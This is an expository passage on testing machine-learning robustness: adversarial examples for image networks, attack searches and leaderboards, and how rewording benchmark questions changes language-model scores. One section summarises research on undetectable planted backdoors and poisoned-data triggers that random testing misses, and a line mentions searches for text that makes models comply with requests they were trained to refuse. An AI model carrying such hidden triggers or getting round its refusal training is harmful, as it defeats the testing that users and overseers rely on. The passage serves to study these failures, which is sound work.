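Suppose no value may change by more than ε. The weighted sum rises most if every value with a positive weight goes up by ε and every value with a negative weight goes down by ε. Each change then adds ε|wᵢ| to the sum, so with n values and weights of average absolute value m, the sum rises by εmn.

Now let each change be +ε or −ε at random. The terms mostly cancel, and the expected shift is zero. If all the weights have size m, the typical shift (the standard deviation) is εm√n. For the 150,528 values above, on a scale from 0 to 1 with ε = 1/255:

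- Changes aligned with the weights shift the total by 150,528m/255, or about 590m.
- Changes of random sign shift it by about 388m/255, or about 1.5m.

With equal weights, the first figure is √n times the second, here 388 times, whatever the value of m. Unequal weights make the second figure somewhat larger. Designers tend to use smaller weights when there are more inputs, so neither shift is necessarily large in absolute terms.

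Suppose the label flips if the total falls by 15m. With random signs, a fall that large is nearly ten standard deviations and has a probability below 10⁻²¹. A million random variations of the image would all pass, and the zero-failure bound they support would be true. Yet a search that uses the weights can find a failure at once by changing about 3,800 of the values, or 2.5%, by one step each in the direction that lowers the total. The class is therefore not uniform, even though its failure rate is tiny.

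Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks inherit this weakness because designers choose units that behave almost linearly, which makes training easier. Their method computes how the network's error changes with each pixel at the original image, then moves every pixel one small step in the direction that increases the error. This often works, but it is less clear that near-linearity is the reason. If it were, one would expect the original and altered images to lie in the same linear region, or at least in regions with similar slopes. Sotoudeh and Thakur checked this on several networks and found many regions between the two images, typically more than in a random direction. The slopes along the way differed from the slope at the original image by more than 250% on average. This is evidence against the view that a deep network is almost linear near an image. The arithmetic for a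 single unit still holds, and the networks did mislabel the altered images in their comparison, even though the slope used to produce those images was a poor estimate of the slopes along most of the path.

### From noise errors to nearby errors

A second line of theory starts from errors that random tests do find. Take an image that a classifier labels correctly and add Gaussian noise, that is, an independent random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to each of its n values. Suppose the boundary beyond which the classifier errs is flat and lies at distance d from the image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is itself a bell-curve variable with standard deviation σ. The noisy image is an error when this part exceeds d. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below t, the error rate is

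μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

An error rate of 1% gives d = 2.33σ for any number of values n. The noise typically moves the image by about σ√n, which is about 388σ for 150,528 values. The nearest error is therefore about 167 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy image is.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, compare distances from an input when the noise has σ = 0.1. The nearest error is 0.23 from the input. A typical noisy point is closer than that in three dimensions, at 0.17, but it is 5.54 away in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

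Passing more noisy tests helps surprisingly little. This table combines the formula with the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence:

| Error rate under noise | Nearest error, if the boundary is flat | Passes needed to support a rate this low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33σ | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09σ | about 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75σ | about 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00σ | about 3 billion |

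Ten million times as many passes buy a safe distance 2.6 times as large, and 6σ is still tiny beside 388σ.

The boundaries of real networks are not flat. To see how much this matters, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which each test image had a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the flat-boundary prediction, but some differed. For one CIFAR-10 image, the predicted distance to a particular wrong label was 0.081, and the search found that label at 0.159. For a photograph of a panda, the predicted distance was 0.246 and the search found the label at 0.189, but a search for any wrong label found one at 0.024. One MNIST network, trained on adversarial examples, did not fit the pattern. It resisted small changes better than an ordinary network but did no better under noise.

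A boundary that breaks the formula is easy to construct. A classifier could err on every image more than about 390σ from the original and on none closer. Its error rate under noise would again be about 1%, because nearly all noise vectors are about 388σ long, but the nearest error would be about 390σ away, where the formula predicts 2.33σ. Conversely, a thin spike in the boundary pointing at the image could put an error much closer than the formula predicts while hardly changing the error rate.

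Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for a boundary of any shape. If a fraction μ of the noisy images are errors, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary keeps errors as far away as possible. However, the theorem only concerns typical noisy images. In the example of the surrounding shell, these are close to errors, while the clean image in the middle is not.

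### Twenty million passes on two spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues removed the noise and studied inputs from the task itself. They invented an exactly specified task, which was to decide whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points, and it correctly classified all 20 million fresh random points in the test. By the zero-failure bound, its error rate is below about 1 in 7 million at 95% confidence.

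They then searched for errors by moving points along their sphere, so that every candidate was a legitimate input. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the search found errors an average of 0.18 away, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

Any one coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n, or 0.045 for n = 500, so nearly all the sphere's area is close to the equator, whichever direction is chosen as north. Suppose a network's errors fill a cap around the north pole with 1% of the area. The edge of that cap is only about 2.33/√500, or 0.10, above the equator, so a typical point is close to an error. Gilmer and colleagues proved that a cap is the arrangement that keeps errors furthest away on average. For an error rate of 1 in 10 million, that average distance is at most about 0.23. Their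 networks came close to such limits, so rearranging the same number of errors would have helped little.

The theorem does not constrain a classifier with no errors, and such a classifier exists for this task. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere). The network is correct everywhere if its 500 coefficients all fall between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, it reached a perfect solution. With a million training points, 325 of the coefficients were wrong, but the wrong values cancelled out for almost every input, leaving an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰. This flaw resembles Myers's special check for 3842, except that no programmer wrote it. Random testing would practically never expose it, but anyone who reads the coefficients can see which directions lead to errors.

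Researchers dispute how far this explains errors on photographs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the geometry of spheres is probably not enough, since real images do not spread evenly over a sphere and people do not judge similarity by straight-line distance. Pal, Sulam and Vidal make the objection precise in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023). They proved that a classifier can resist small changes only if the data for at least one label concentrate in a tiny part of the input space. They also proved that a resistant classifier exists if each label's data concentrate in a small set well apart from the others. This classifier extends each label to the space around its set. Human vision suggests that natural images may be concentrated in this way. But the proof doesn't provide a general way to find such a classifier,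 and ordinary training may well miss it.

Some of the nearby errors may be on inputs that could never occur. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied an artificial visual task and found 90% fewer adversarial errors when they allowed only changes that led to other images the task could produce. The remaining errors tended to be on images that were hard for people too. On the spheres, by contrast, all the errors were on legitimate inputs. An error on an image that no camera would produce does not raise the failure rate in daily use, but it matters if somebody can feed that image to the system.

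### Exceptions that someone plants

The exceptions so far have been accidents of training, but someone can also create one deliberately by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a network can contain a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing would find.

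"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a dishonest trainer who delivers a classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can alter any input slightly so that the classifier changes its answer. A tester with black-box access to this classifier and an honest version can submit inputs to both and see their answers. Without the key, the tester cannot find even one input on which the two differ, except with negligible probability. The proof assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures, which computers use to check who sent a message. A tester who could reliably find a difference could also forge a signature.

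The zero-failure bound still holds for a backdoored network. Backdoor failures are too rare to turn up under any distribution that the tester can feasibly sample, so the tester can correctly claim that the failure rate is low. The tester cannot claim that nobody can find a failure, because the trainer can produce one on demand. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for one restricted family of models, even a full description of the model and its training data does not help the tester. Access to the weights might still help with other models. These theorems establish what a capable and dishonest trainer could do, but they don't estimate how often anyone does it.

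Hidden triggers could also arise from poisoned training data, without any cryptography. A batch of data that seems harmless when a developer tries it alone might still create a backdoor when mixed with other data. No theorem shows that these backdoors are undetectable, so a good search may find them, but random prompts that lack the trigger will not.

### From pixels to words

A language model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and computes with these vectors much as an image classifier computes with pixels. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a transformer, the network design behind most language models, also divides its input space into linear regions if it reads a single vector and has ReLU-like units. With several tokens, the weight each token gets depends on the text itself, so the function may be nonlinear even where the units'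 on/off pattern is fixed. This difference matters more than the discreteness of text, since digital images are discrete too. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) extends region counts to transformers using the piecewise-linear functions they can approximate.

A person typing a prompt can reach only the vectors that stand for actual tokens, so they cannot shift a word by 1/255 as they could a pixel. The smallest possible edit replaces, adds or removes a token, which can change the input vectors a lot. A small edit can also change the meaning. For example, adding "not" to a question may reverse the right answer. The formula d = 2.33σ therefore has no direct counterpart for prompts. A tester can draw random rewordings, but first has to decide how to generate them and which ones preserve the meaning.

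The contrast between random and deliberate changes also holds for prompts, but it is weaker for short ones. Suppose a prompt has n places where the writer can choose between two equally good words, and each choice shifts the model's score by the same amount s in one direction or the other. Deliberate choices shift the score by ns, and random ones typically by s√n. The ratio is again √n, which is about 4.5 for 20 places and 45 for 2,000, compared with 388 for the image. In a real model, the effects of words need not add up this way. One word may matter more than all the others together, in which case testing a modest random sample could reveal the failure.

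A version of the distance results holds as well. Let a fraction μ of all the combinations of words fail, and count how many words one must change to get from a random combination to the nearest failing one. Changing one word alters this count by at most 1. By a standard result, McDiarmid's inequality, a count of this kind with average M falls to zero with probability at most exp(−2M²/n). It is zero exactly when the combination itself fails, which has probability μ, so

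M ≤ √(n ln(1/μ)/2)

If a prompt has 20 places and 1% of its versions fail, a version is on average at most 6.8 changes from the nearest failing one. This limit is weak, because two random versions differ in only about 10 places. With 2,000 places, the limit is 68 changes, while two random versions differ in about 1,000. Long prompts therefore behave more like images, provided that the choices are independent and all preserve the meaning. As with noisy images, the result applies to typical versions, not to the canonical prompt in particular.

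A sentence with 20 places and two possible words for each has 1,048,576 versions, and a tester could run them all. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the tester would then know its answer to every version on this list. The test would not cover versions that reorder the sentence or translate it, and it would not rule out a planted trigger. A trigger can be an ordinary phrase, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ phrases of ten tokens.

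## Experiments that make small changes to images

### The first searches

The first deliberate searches for adversarial examples are more than a decade old. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image x that a network labelled correctly, chose a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network give that label. They could not find the smallest change exactly, so they looked for an r that minimised

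c|r| + loss(x + r, wrong label)

while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the network becomes surer of the wrong label. The constant c sets how heavily the size of the change counts, and they tried different values until they had a small change that still flipped the label.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes a search for small changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. The paper applies the search to small networks trained on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and to AlexNet, a 2012 network that labels photographs from the ImageNet dataset. The search found such a change for every image tried. The altered MNIST digits were still easy to read, but the network got none of them right. It got 51% right when the digits were instead altered with random noise so strong that people could hardly read them.

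Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are so rare among possible inputs that a test set almost never contains one, yet they lie close to nearly every test image.

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the slow search with a single step that changes every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the network's error. On MNIST, they used ε = 0.25, which visibly changes the digits but leaves them readable. This raised the error rate of one type of network from about 1% to 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong labels was 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the same method made another network mislabel 87% of the images.

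They also tried adversarial training, which includes altered images in training and recomputes them as the weights change. The error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained on random changes of the same maximum size instead, the error rate was 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. This fits the arithmetic for a single unit, in which random changes mostly cancel out.

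The altered images also fooled networks other than the one they were made for. Images made using the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, and images made using the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time. An attacker who cannot see a network's weights can therefore make adversarial examples using a substitute network and try them on the target.

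### How a search works step by step

The 17.9% counts only errors that a single step can find. Researchers now usually take many smaller steps, a method called projected gradient descent:

1. Choose an image that the network labels correctly, and set a limit ε on how far any colour value may move.
2. Start from the image itself or from a random point within the limit.
3. Compute how quickly the loss for the right label changes with each colour value.
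4. Move every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Pull back any value that has passed the limit or is no longer a valid colour.
6. Check the label. If it is wrong, the altered image is an adversarial example. If it is still right, return to step 3 with the new image.
7. After a set number of rounds without success, start again from another random point or try a different method.

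With ε = 4/255, a colour value of 120 can change to any value from 116 to 124. The researcher repeats the search for every image in a test set. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly and for which the search finds no error within the limit. Clean accuracy is the network's accuracy on the unaltered images.

This design tests the third claim about a class, that nobody can find a failure with a stated amount of effort and access. Here the access is complete, because step 3 uses the weights. A successful search refutes that claim for the image tested, along with the claim that all nearby images behave alike. An unsuccessful search is weaker evidence, because a better one may still succeed. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists results for an adversarially trained ResNet-101 network on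 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The network classified 71.0% correctly with no attack, 46.5% after 100 steps of projected gradient descent, and 42.2% after AutoAttack, a standard set of four attack methods. So for at least 4% of the photographs, the first attack missed a nearby error that AutoAttack found. Only a proof can rule out errors that every search has missed, and certified robustness aims to provide one.

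Researchers have since applied the same idea to language models, searching for text that makes a model answer wrongly or comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for this kind of test, applies AutoAttack to networks that researchers submit. It also accepts attacks that outsiders design against a particular network, since a defence can be tuned to resist AutoAttack.

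 Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compiled the leaderboard's results in July 2026. The most robust network in each category scored as follows:

| Test images | Largest change allowed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | 8/255 per colour value | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | straight-line distance of 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 labels) | 8/255 per colour value | 75.1% | 44.8% |
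| ImageNet (1,000 labels) | 4/255 per colour value | 78.8% | 62.1% |

On ImageNet, the gap between clean and robust accuracy is about 17 percentage points. AutoAttack therefore finds small changes that make the network mislabel roughly one in five of the photographs it had labeled correctly. On CIFAR-100, the proportion is two in five.

The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures show no progress in 2025 or the first half of 2026. That may be because the problem is hard or because researchers have lost interest in this test.

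Robust networks are also less accurate on unaltered photographs. The best ordinary network in Bunzel's comparison classifies 91.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly, 12 points more than the most robust one. Part of that difference comes from better designs and more training data. On average, the 30 robust ImageNet networks score 8.5 points lower than ordinarily trained networks of the same design. An operator who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer the ordinary network.

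Many critics doubt that these tests matter outside security. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, call such pixel changes contrived and unlikely to occur in practice. RobustBench responds on its website by listing uses for this kind of robustness, including security and resistance to kinds of change that were absent from training. The objection is strong for a camera that sorts parcels, because nobody is altering its images to fool it. It is weaker for a filter that screens uploaded pictures, since people may alter pictures to evade it, although they have no particular reason to keep the changes tiny.

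### Rotations, blur and weather

Engstrom and colleagues tested changes that need no attacker. They rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width and height. For each image they tried one random change, the worst of ten random changes, and the worst of a grid of 775 combinations. The ordinary networks got these shares right:

| Images | Unaltered | One random change | Worst of ten | Worst of 775 |
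|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

The column for one random change estimates a failure rate, which is the second claim. The estimate applies to rotations and shifts drawn evenly from the permitted range. Everyday photographs are probably straighter, so the failure rate on them may be lower.

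The last column shows whether all versions of an image behave alike. On CIFAR-10, 92.6% of images pass unaltered but only 2.8% pass in every version on the grid, so about nine in ten images belong to a class that mixes successes and failures. The share of failures also varies a good deal from image to image. In the test with ten random changes, 20.1% of CIFAR-10 images passed all ten. That figure would have been only 0.7% if every image had the same 39% failure rate, and 60.9% if each class contained only successes or only failures.

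Shifting a picture can push part of an object out of the frame, which could explain some errors. To check this, Engstrom and colleagues added a black border so that nothing was lost, and retrained the networks on the bordered images. Accuracy on the worst version of each image was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

The angles that caused errors often fell into several separate ranges. Boundary value analysis would be a poor guide, because a network can pass at 0 and 30 degrees and fail somewhere between them. Following the gradient to find errors also worked badly. On CIFAR-10 it reduced accuracy only to 62.7%, while taking the worst of ten random changes reduced it to 20.1%. A researcher who relied on the gradient method, which works well for pixel changes, would have greatly overestimated the network's resistance to rotation.

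Resistance to pixel changes did not extend to rotations either. An MNIST network trained against pixel attacks classified only 1.2% of digits correctly when each was given its worst-case rotation and shift, compared with 26.0% for the ordinary network. Adding random rotations and shifts to the training images raised worst-case accuracy from 2.8% to 58.9% on CIFAR-10, but only from 31.4% to 32.9% on ImageNet.

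*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) covered a wider range of everyday damage. Its benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 75 computer-generated corruptions to ImageNet photographs, including noise, blur and simulated weather. The benchmark does not search for the worst case, so it estimates failure rates and does not test the third claim. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that relative robustness, which compares a network's errors on corrupted images with its errors on clean ones, had barely changed between AlexNet and the later ResNet networks, which were much more accurate on clean images.

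Their companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, gradually alters a photograph over a sequence of images and measures how stable the network's answers are. A defence against adversarial examples made the answers substantially more stable, even though attackers had already found a way around it. This supports the reply in RobustBench that work on small pixel changes can have wider benefits, but the rotation results show that the benefits do not extend to every kind of change.

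A network's failure rate on ImageNet-C depends on the benchmark's mix of corruptions. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review, quotes an objection that such benchmarks underestimate robustness in many applications because they give the network no chance to adapt when the same corruption recurs. A camera in fog may produce foggy pictures for hours, and a system could adjust to them after the first few.

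### Predictive features that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that networks respond to some changes people ignore because those changes contain patterns that help to predict the label. People don't notice these patterns, but training a network only for accuracy encourages it to use them.

In the main experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to a person. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network gave it a randomly chosen label, then relabelled the image to match. A picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". A new network trained only on these images correctly labelled 63% of the unaltered test images, compared with 10% for guessing.

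With random labels, a few visible clues could still have pointed to the correct answer. In a stricter version, the experimenters therefore changed the labels by a fixed rule, so that every cat, for instance, was labeled a deer. A network that relied on the visible features would then call real cats deer. The new network still got 44% of the test photographs right, so it must have learned something useful from the tiny changes.

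Several research groups published replies. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts that even initial sceptics failed to refute the experiment and instead replicated and extended it. But the experiment does not show that every adversarial example contains useful patterns, and one group replied that some are just errors. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by letting them overlap. A change to one feature can then interfere with others.

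If the 2019 account is even partly right, a tester who groups images by how they look ignores something the network uses. Ordinary test photographs will not expose this problem, because the hidden patterns and the visible object in them usually indicate the same label.

### When the label should change but does not

In the experiments so far, networks changed their answers when they should not have. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied the opposite fault, which they call excessive invariance. The network's output stays the same even though the content of the image has changed in a way that matters.

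To find such images, they built a network that loses no information and can therefore run backwards. It turns an image of 150,528 colour values into 150,528 other numbers. The first 1,000 are the scores for the ImageNet labels, and the remaining 149,528 play no part in choosing a label. They combined the scores from a picture of one object with the remaining numbers from a picture of another, then ran the network backwards. The new image had exactly the first picture's scores but looked like the second picture. If the scores captured what people look at, it should have resembled the first.

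The network's error rate on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 29.5%, similar to that of common designs of the time, so its training had not failed. A gradient search produced nearly the same effect on ResNet-152, a standard network that cannot be run backwards. These searches are deliberate, so they bear on the third claim, but they cover a much larger class of images than the pixel attacks do. The class is every image that a person would give the second label, however far it is from any photograph in the test set.

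A network's own classes can be too fine, as when an adversarial example separates images that should share a label. Excessive invariance is the opposite fault: the classes are too coarse, so the network gives the same output for images that need different labels. A tester who only checks whether the output stays the same would count this fault as a success. Finding it requires tests in which the correct label changes.

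Jacobsen and colleagues also produced the fault without running a network backwards. They added one pixel to the edge of each MNIST training image, and the pixel's position revealed the digit. A ResNet made no errors on these images. When they removed the pixel, the network mislabelled 73.8% of the images, although the digits had not changed. In another version, the background texture revealed the digit during training. When they then paired textures with digits at random, the error rate was 87.8%, close to the 90% expected from guessing. This experiment bears on the second claim because the failure rate was zero on one distribution and very high on another that a person would find just as easy.

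*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist small changes were more vulnerable to invariance errors than undefended ones. This can happen when training requires the same label for every image within a fixed distance of the original. If a few strokes within that distance turn a 3 into an 8, training rewards the classifier for still labelling it a 3.

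### Robust networks compared with people

Reznik and colleagues tested whether modern robust networks divide images into the same categories as people. They took two networks and two labels, such as lion and race car, and adjusted the input to an image generator until one network favoured "lion" and the other "race car". They made 1,008 such pictures using four robust networks. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

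People made the same choice as the majority of the other nine judges about 85 to 87% of the time. The four networks matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, even though all four rank among the stronger robust classifiers.

The design forces the average to be about 50%, so that figure is not evidence of guessing. The two networks being compared always disagree, so exactly one of them matches each person's answer. The four networks could still have scored differently from one another. If one had shared people's categories, it could have scored about 86% while the others scored lower.

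A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. On average, they matched a person's choice 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not match people noticeably better, although 17 is a small sample for detecting such a link.

The leaderboard tests only small neighbourhoods around real photographs, so these results do not contradict it. A network can keep the right label throughout those neighbourhoods and still label images outside them differently from people. Because a search produced the pictures, the experiment cannot show how often such disagreements would occur in ordinary use.

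## Experiments that reword benchmark questions

Researchers test how well a benchmark's standard prompts represent other wordings by asking a language model the same questions in several ways and comparing the results. As in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments with rotated photographs, they first decide which changes should not matter, then measure how much the results vary.

### Early findings

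Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts, such as separators, capital letters and spacing. They found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning, as Sadrieh recounts in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). A gap that large was not typical, and the models date from 2023 or earlier.

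Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, instead paraphrased the instructions given to models. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with over 6.5 million test instances in all. Paraphrasing changed the models' scores and ranking. Larger models were not necessarily more consistent across paraphrases. Sadrieh cites a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues of the Llama 2 chat models, released in 2023. The largest model scored 45 points lower with its worst prompt than with its best, and its scores varied slightly more between prompts than the smallest model's.

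### What Brittlebench changes

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested more recent models with a wider range of changes. They took six multiple-choice benchmarks, covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, logic and common misconceptions, and altered the questions in 15 ways. These fall into four groups:

- **Word-level changes:** typos, missing function words such as "the", extra spaces, and words split in two or run together.
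- **Padding:** five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the beginning and end of the prompt.
- **Augmentation:** an added persona, emotional phrase or explanatory paraphrase.
- **Paraphrasing:** new words, a new sentence structure or a free rewording, all written by the language model GPT-4o.

They tested two commercial models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The other six were open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families of 2024 and 2025. GPT-5 ran with its internal reasoning at the minimum setting, so its results may understate what it can do.

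Romanou and colleagues count a change as meaning-preserving if the right answer stays the same and the prompt still contains everything needed to reach it. For the four word-level changes most likely to break this rule, they used GPT-5 to check 2,400 altered questions. It flagged five as faulty, some because a change to the phrase "greater than" had altered the question's logic. Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and their labels matched GPT-5's on 94% of it. Experts also gave about 98% of the paraphrases one of the top two marks on a five-point scale.

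A question can pass this check and still be unpleasant to read. At the default setting, each word has a 50% chance of getting typos. Such questions belong in the equivalence class because the right answer has not changed. But few users type like that, so these questions would have little weight in an operational distribution.

### Typos and paraphrases

The table gives each model's accuracy on the unaltered questions, then the percentage points it lost under the most damaging change in each group. All figures are averages over the six benchmarks, using prompts without solved examples.

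| Model | Unaltered | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
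| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | no loss |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | no loss |

Word-level changes lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points. Seven of the eight models lost little or nothing under paraphrasing, and the two Llama 3.1 models improved slightly under all three kinds of it. GPT-5 lost more, but its loss varied considerably between benchmarks. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks to see how much GPT-5's average loss depended on them, the 95% interval ran from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

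The small effect of paraphrasing may not carry over to questions that users phrase themselves, which might be harder. Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model tends to standardise the text it rewrites, which could make questions easier for another language model.

How much typos lower accuracy depends on how many there are. The accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B fell fairly steadily as Romanou and colleagues added more typos. Studies with lighter typos report smaller effects. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models, including Gemma 3 from 2025, on French questions and found that even its heavier setting for keyboard typos lowered their scores by only 0.9 to 4.0 points.

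Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, found that a few small spelling mistakes changed models' answers no more than a paraphrase did. They tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on factual questions and on questions about opinions and values. For each question, they calculated the share of variants that produced the model's most common answer. On average this share was 0.93 with spelling mistakes, 0.91 with paraphrased instructions, 0.81 with changes of layout and 0.41 with reordered answer options. The last figure is surprisingly low, because a model that finds the right option in any position would score close to 1 on factual questions, provided that answers are compared by content and not by letter.

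Several small changes to a question can together lower a model's score much more than one change alone. When Romanou and colleagues applied changes in pairs to the questions in one benchmark, some pairs lowered Qwen 3 8B's score by about 45 points, and the order of the two changes affected the result. Testing each kind of change separately therefore doesn't cover their combinations.

They also tested two open-weight models on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. Word-level changes reduced the success rate of Qwen 3 32B from 37.2% to 0.9%, and that of Llama 3.3 70B from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the damaged words into their programs, writing `i nt` for `int`, for example, and the programs failed. But a space inside a name changes the meaning of code, so it is doubtful whether these prompts belong in the same class as the originals.

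### Rankings and step-by-step reasoning

Romanou and colleagues report that a single kind of change in wording altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Rewording can therefore matter to someone choosing between models, which it would not if it lowered all scores equally.

Many of these changes are small. Romanou and colleagues compared rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Swapping two neighbours in a list of six gives 0.94. For prompts without solved examples, the average correlation was 0.91 when the researchers added spaces around punctuation, which is roughly one or two such swaps per benchmark. It was between 0.84 and 0.89 for paraphrases, 0.67 for padding with quotation marks and 0.63 for padding with line breaks. Some of the models start only two or three points apart, so a small shift is enough to reverse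 their order. The researchers ran each condition only once, so some of the 63% may be reversals that would also have occurred if they had rerun the same questions.

Romanou and colleagues tested whether reasoning step by step helps Claude Opus 4.5 recover from garbled questions. Asking it to reason this way raised its accuracy on unaltered questions from 92.0% to 93.0%. Typos, missing function words and extra spaces then lowered its accuracy by 2.4 points with reasoning and 2.8 points without. Reasoning may have helped so little because the changes also damaged the reasoning itself, which GPT-5 rated slightly lower on altered questions.

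### Splitting the variance between items and wordings

Losses on some questions can cancel gains on others, so a drop in average accuracy does not show how many questions are sensitive to wording. Romanou and colleagues therefore also split the variation in each model's results into two parts.

Let Yᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers item i correctly in wording j, and 0 if it does not. Let pᵢ be the share of wordings of item i that the model gets right, and let p̄ be its average accuracy over all items. Because every result is 0 or 1, the total variance is p̄(1 − p̄). Adding and subtracting the average of pᵢ² splits this into

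p̄(1 − p̄) = [average of pᵢ² − p̄²] + [average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

The first bracket is the variance between items, which comes from some questions being harder for the model than others. The second is the variance within items, which comes from the model getting some wordings of a question right and others wrong. If an item is homogeneous, pᵢ is 0 or 1 and the item adds nothing to the second bracket. The within-item variance is therefore zero exactly when the uniformity hypothesis holds for every item across the wordings tried.

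Suppose a model answers 72 of 100 questions correctly in every wording, 12 incorrectly in every wording, and the other 16 correctly in half their wordings. Its accuracy is 80%, so the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Only the 16 mixed questions have any variance across wordings, and each has 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The within-item part is therefore 16/100 × 0.25 = 0.04, a quarter of the total.

In Brittlebench, within-item variance made up roughly half the total variance for most of the open-weight models and over a quarter for the two commercial ones. These shares can be much larger than the share of questions that a model gets right in some wordings and wrong in others, especially when the model answers most of the benchmark correctly. For example, if a model is right in every wording of 96 questions and in half the wordings of another four, the total variance is only 0.0196, and within-item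 variance makes up 51% of it, even though only 4% of the questions have mixed results.

Within-item variance can also come from guessing. If a model picks one of four options at random, every question has the same 25% chance of success, and all the variance is within items. Within-item variance was more than half the total variance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models are already about equally good at these two benchmarks, which makes differences in robustness more visible. Guessing may also contribute on GPQA, which is difficult.

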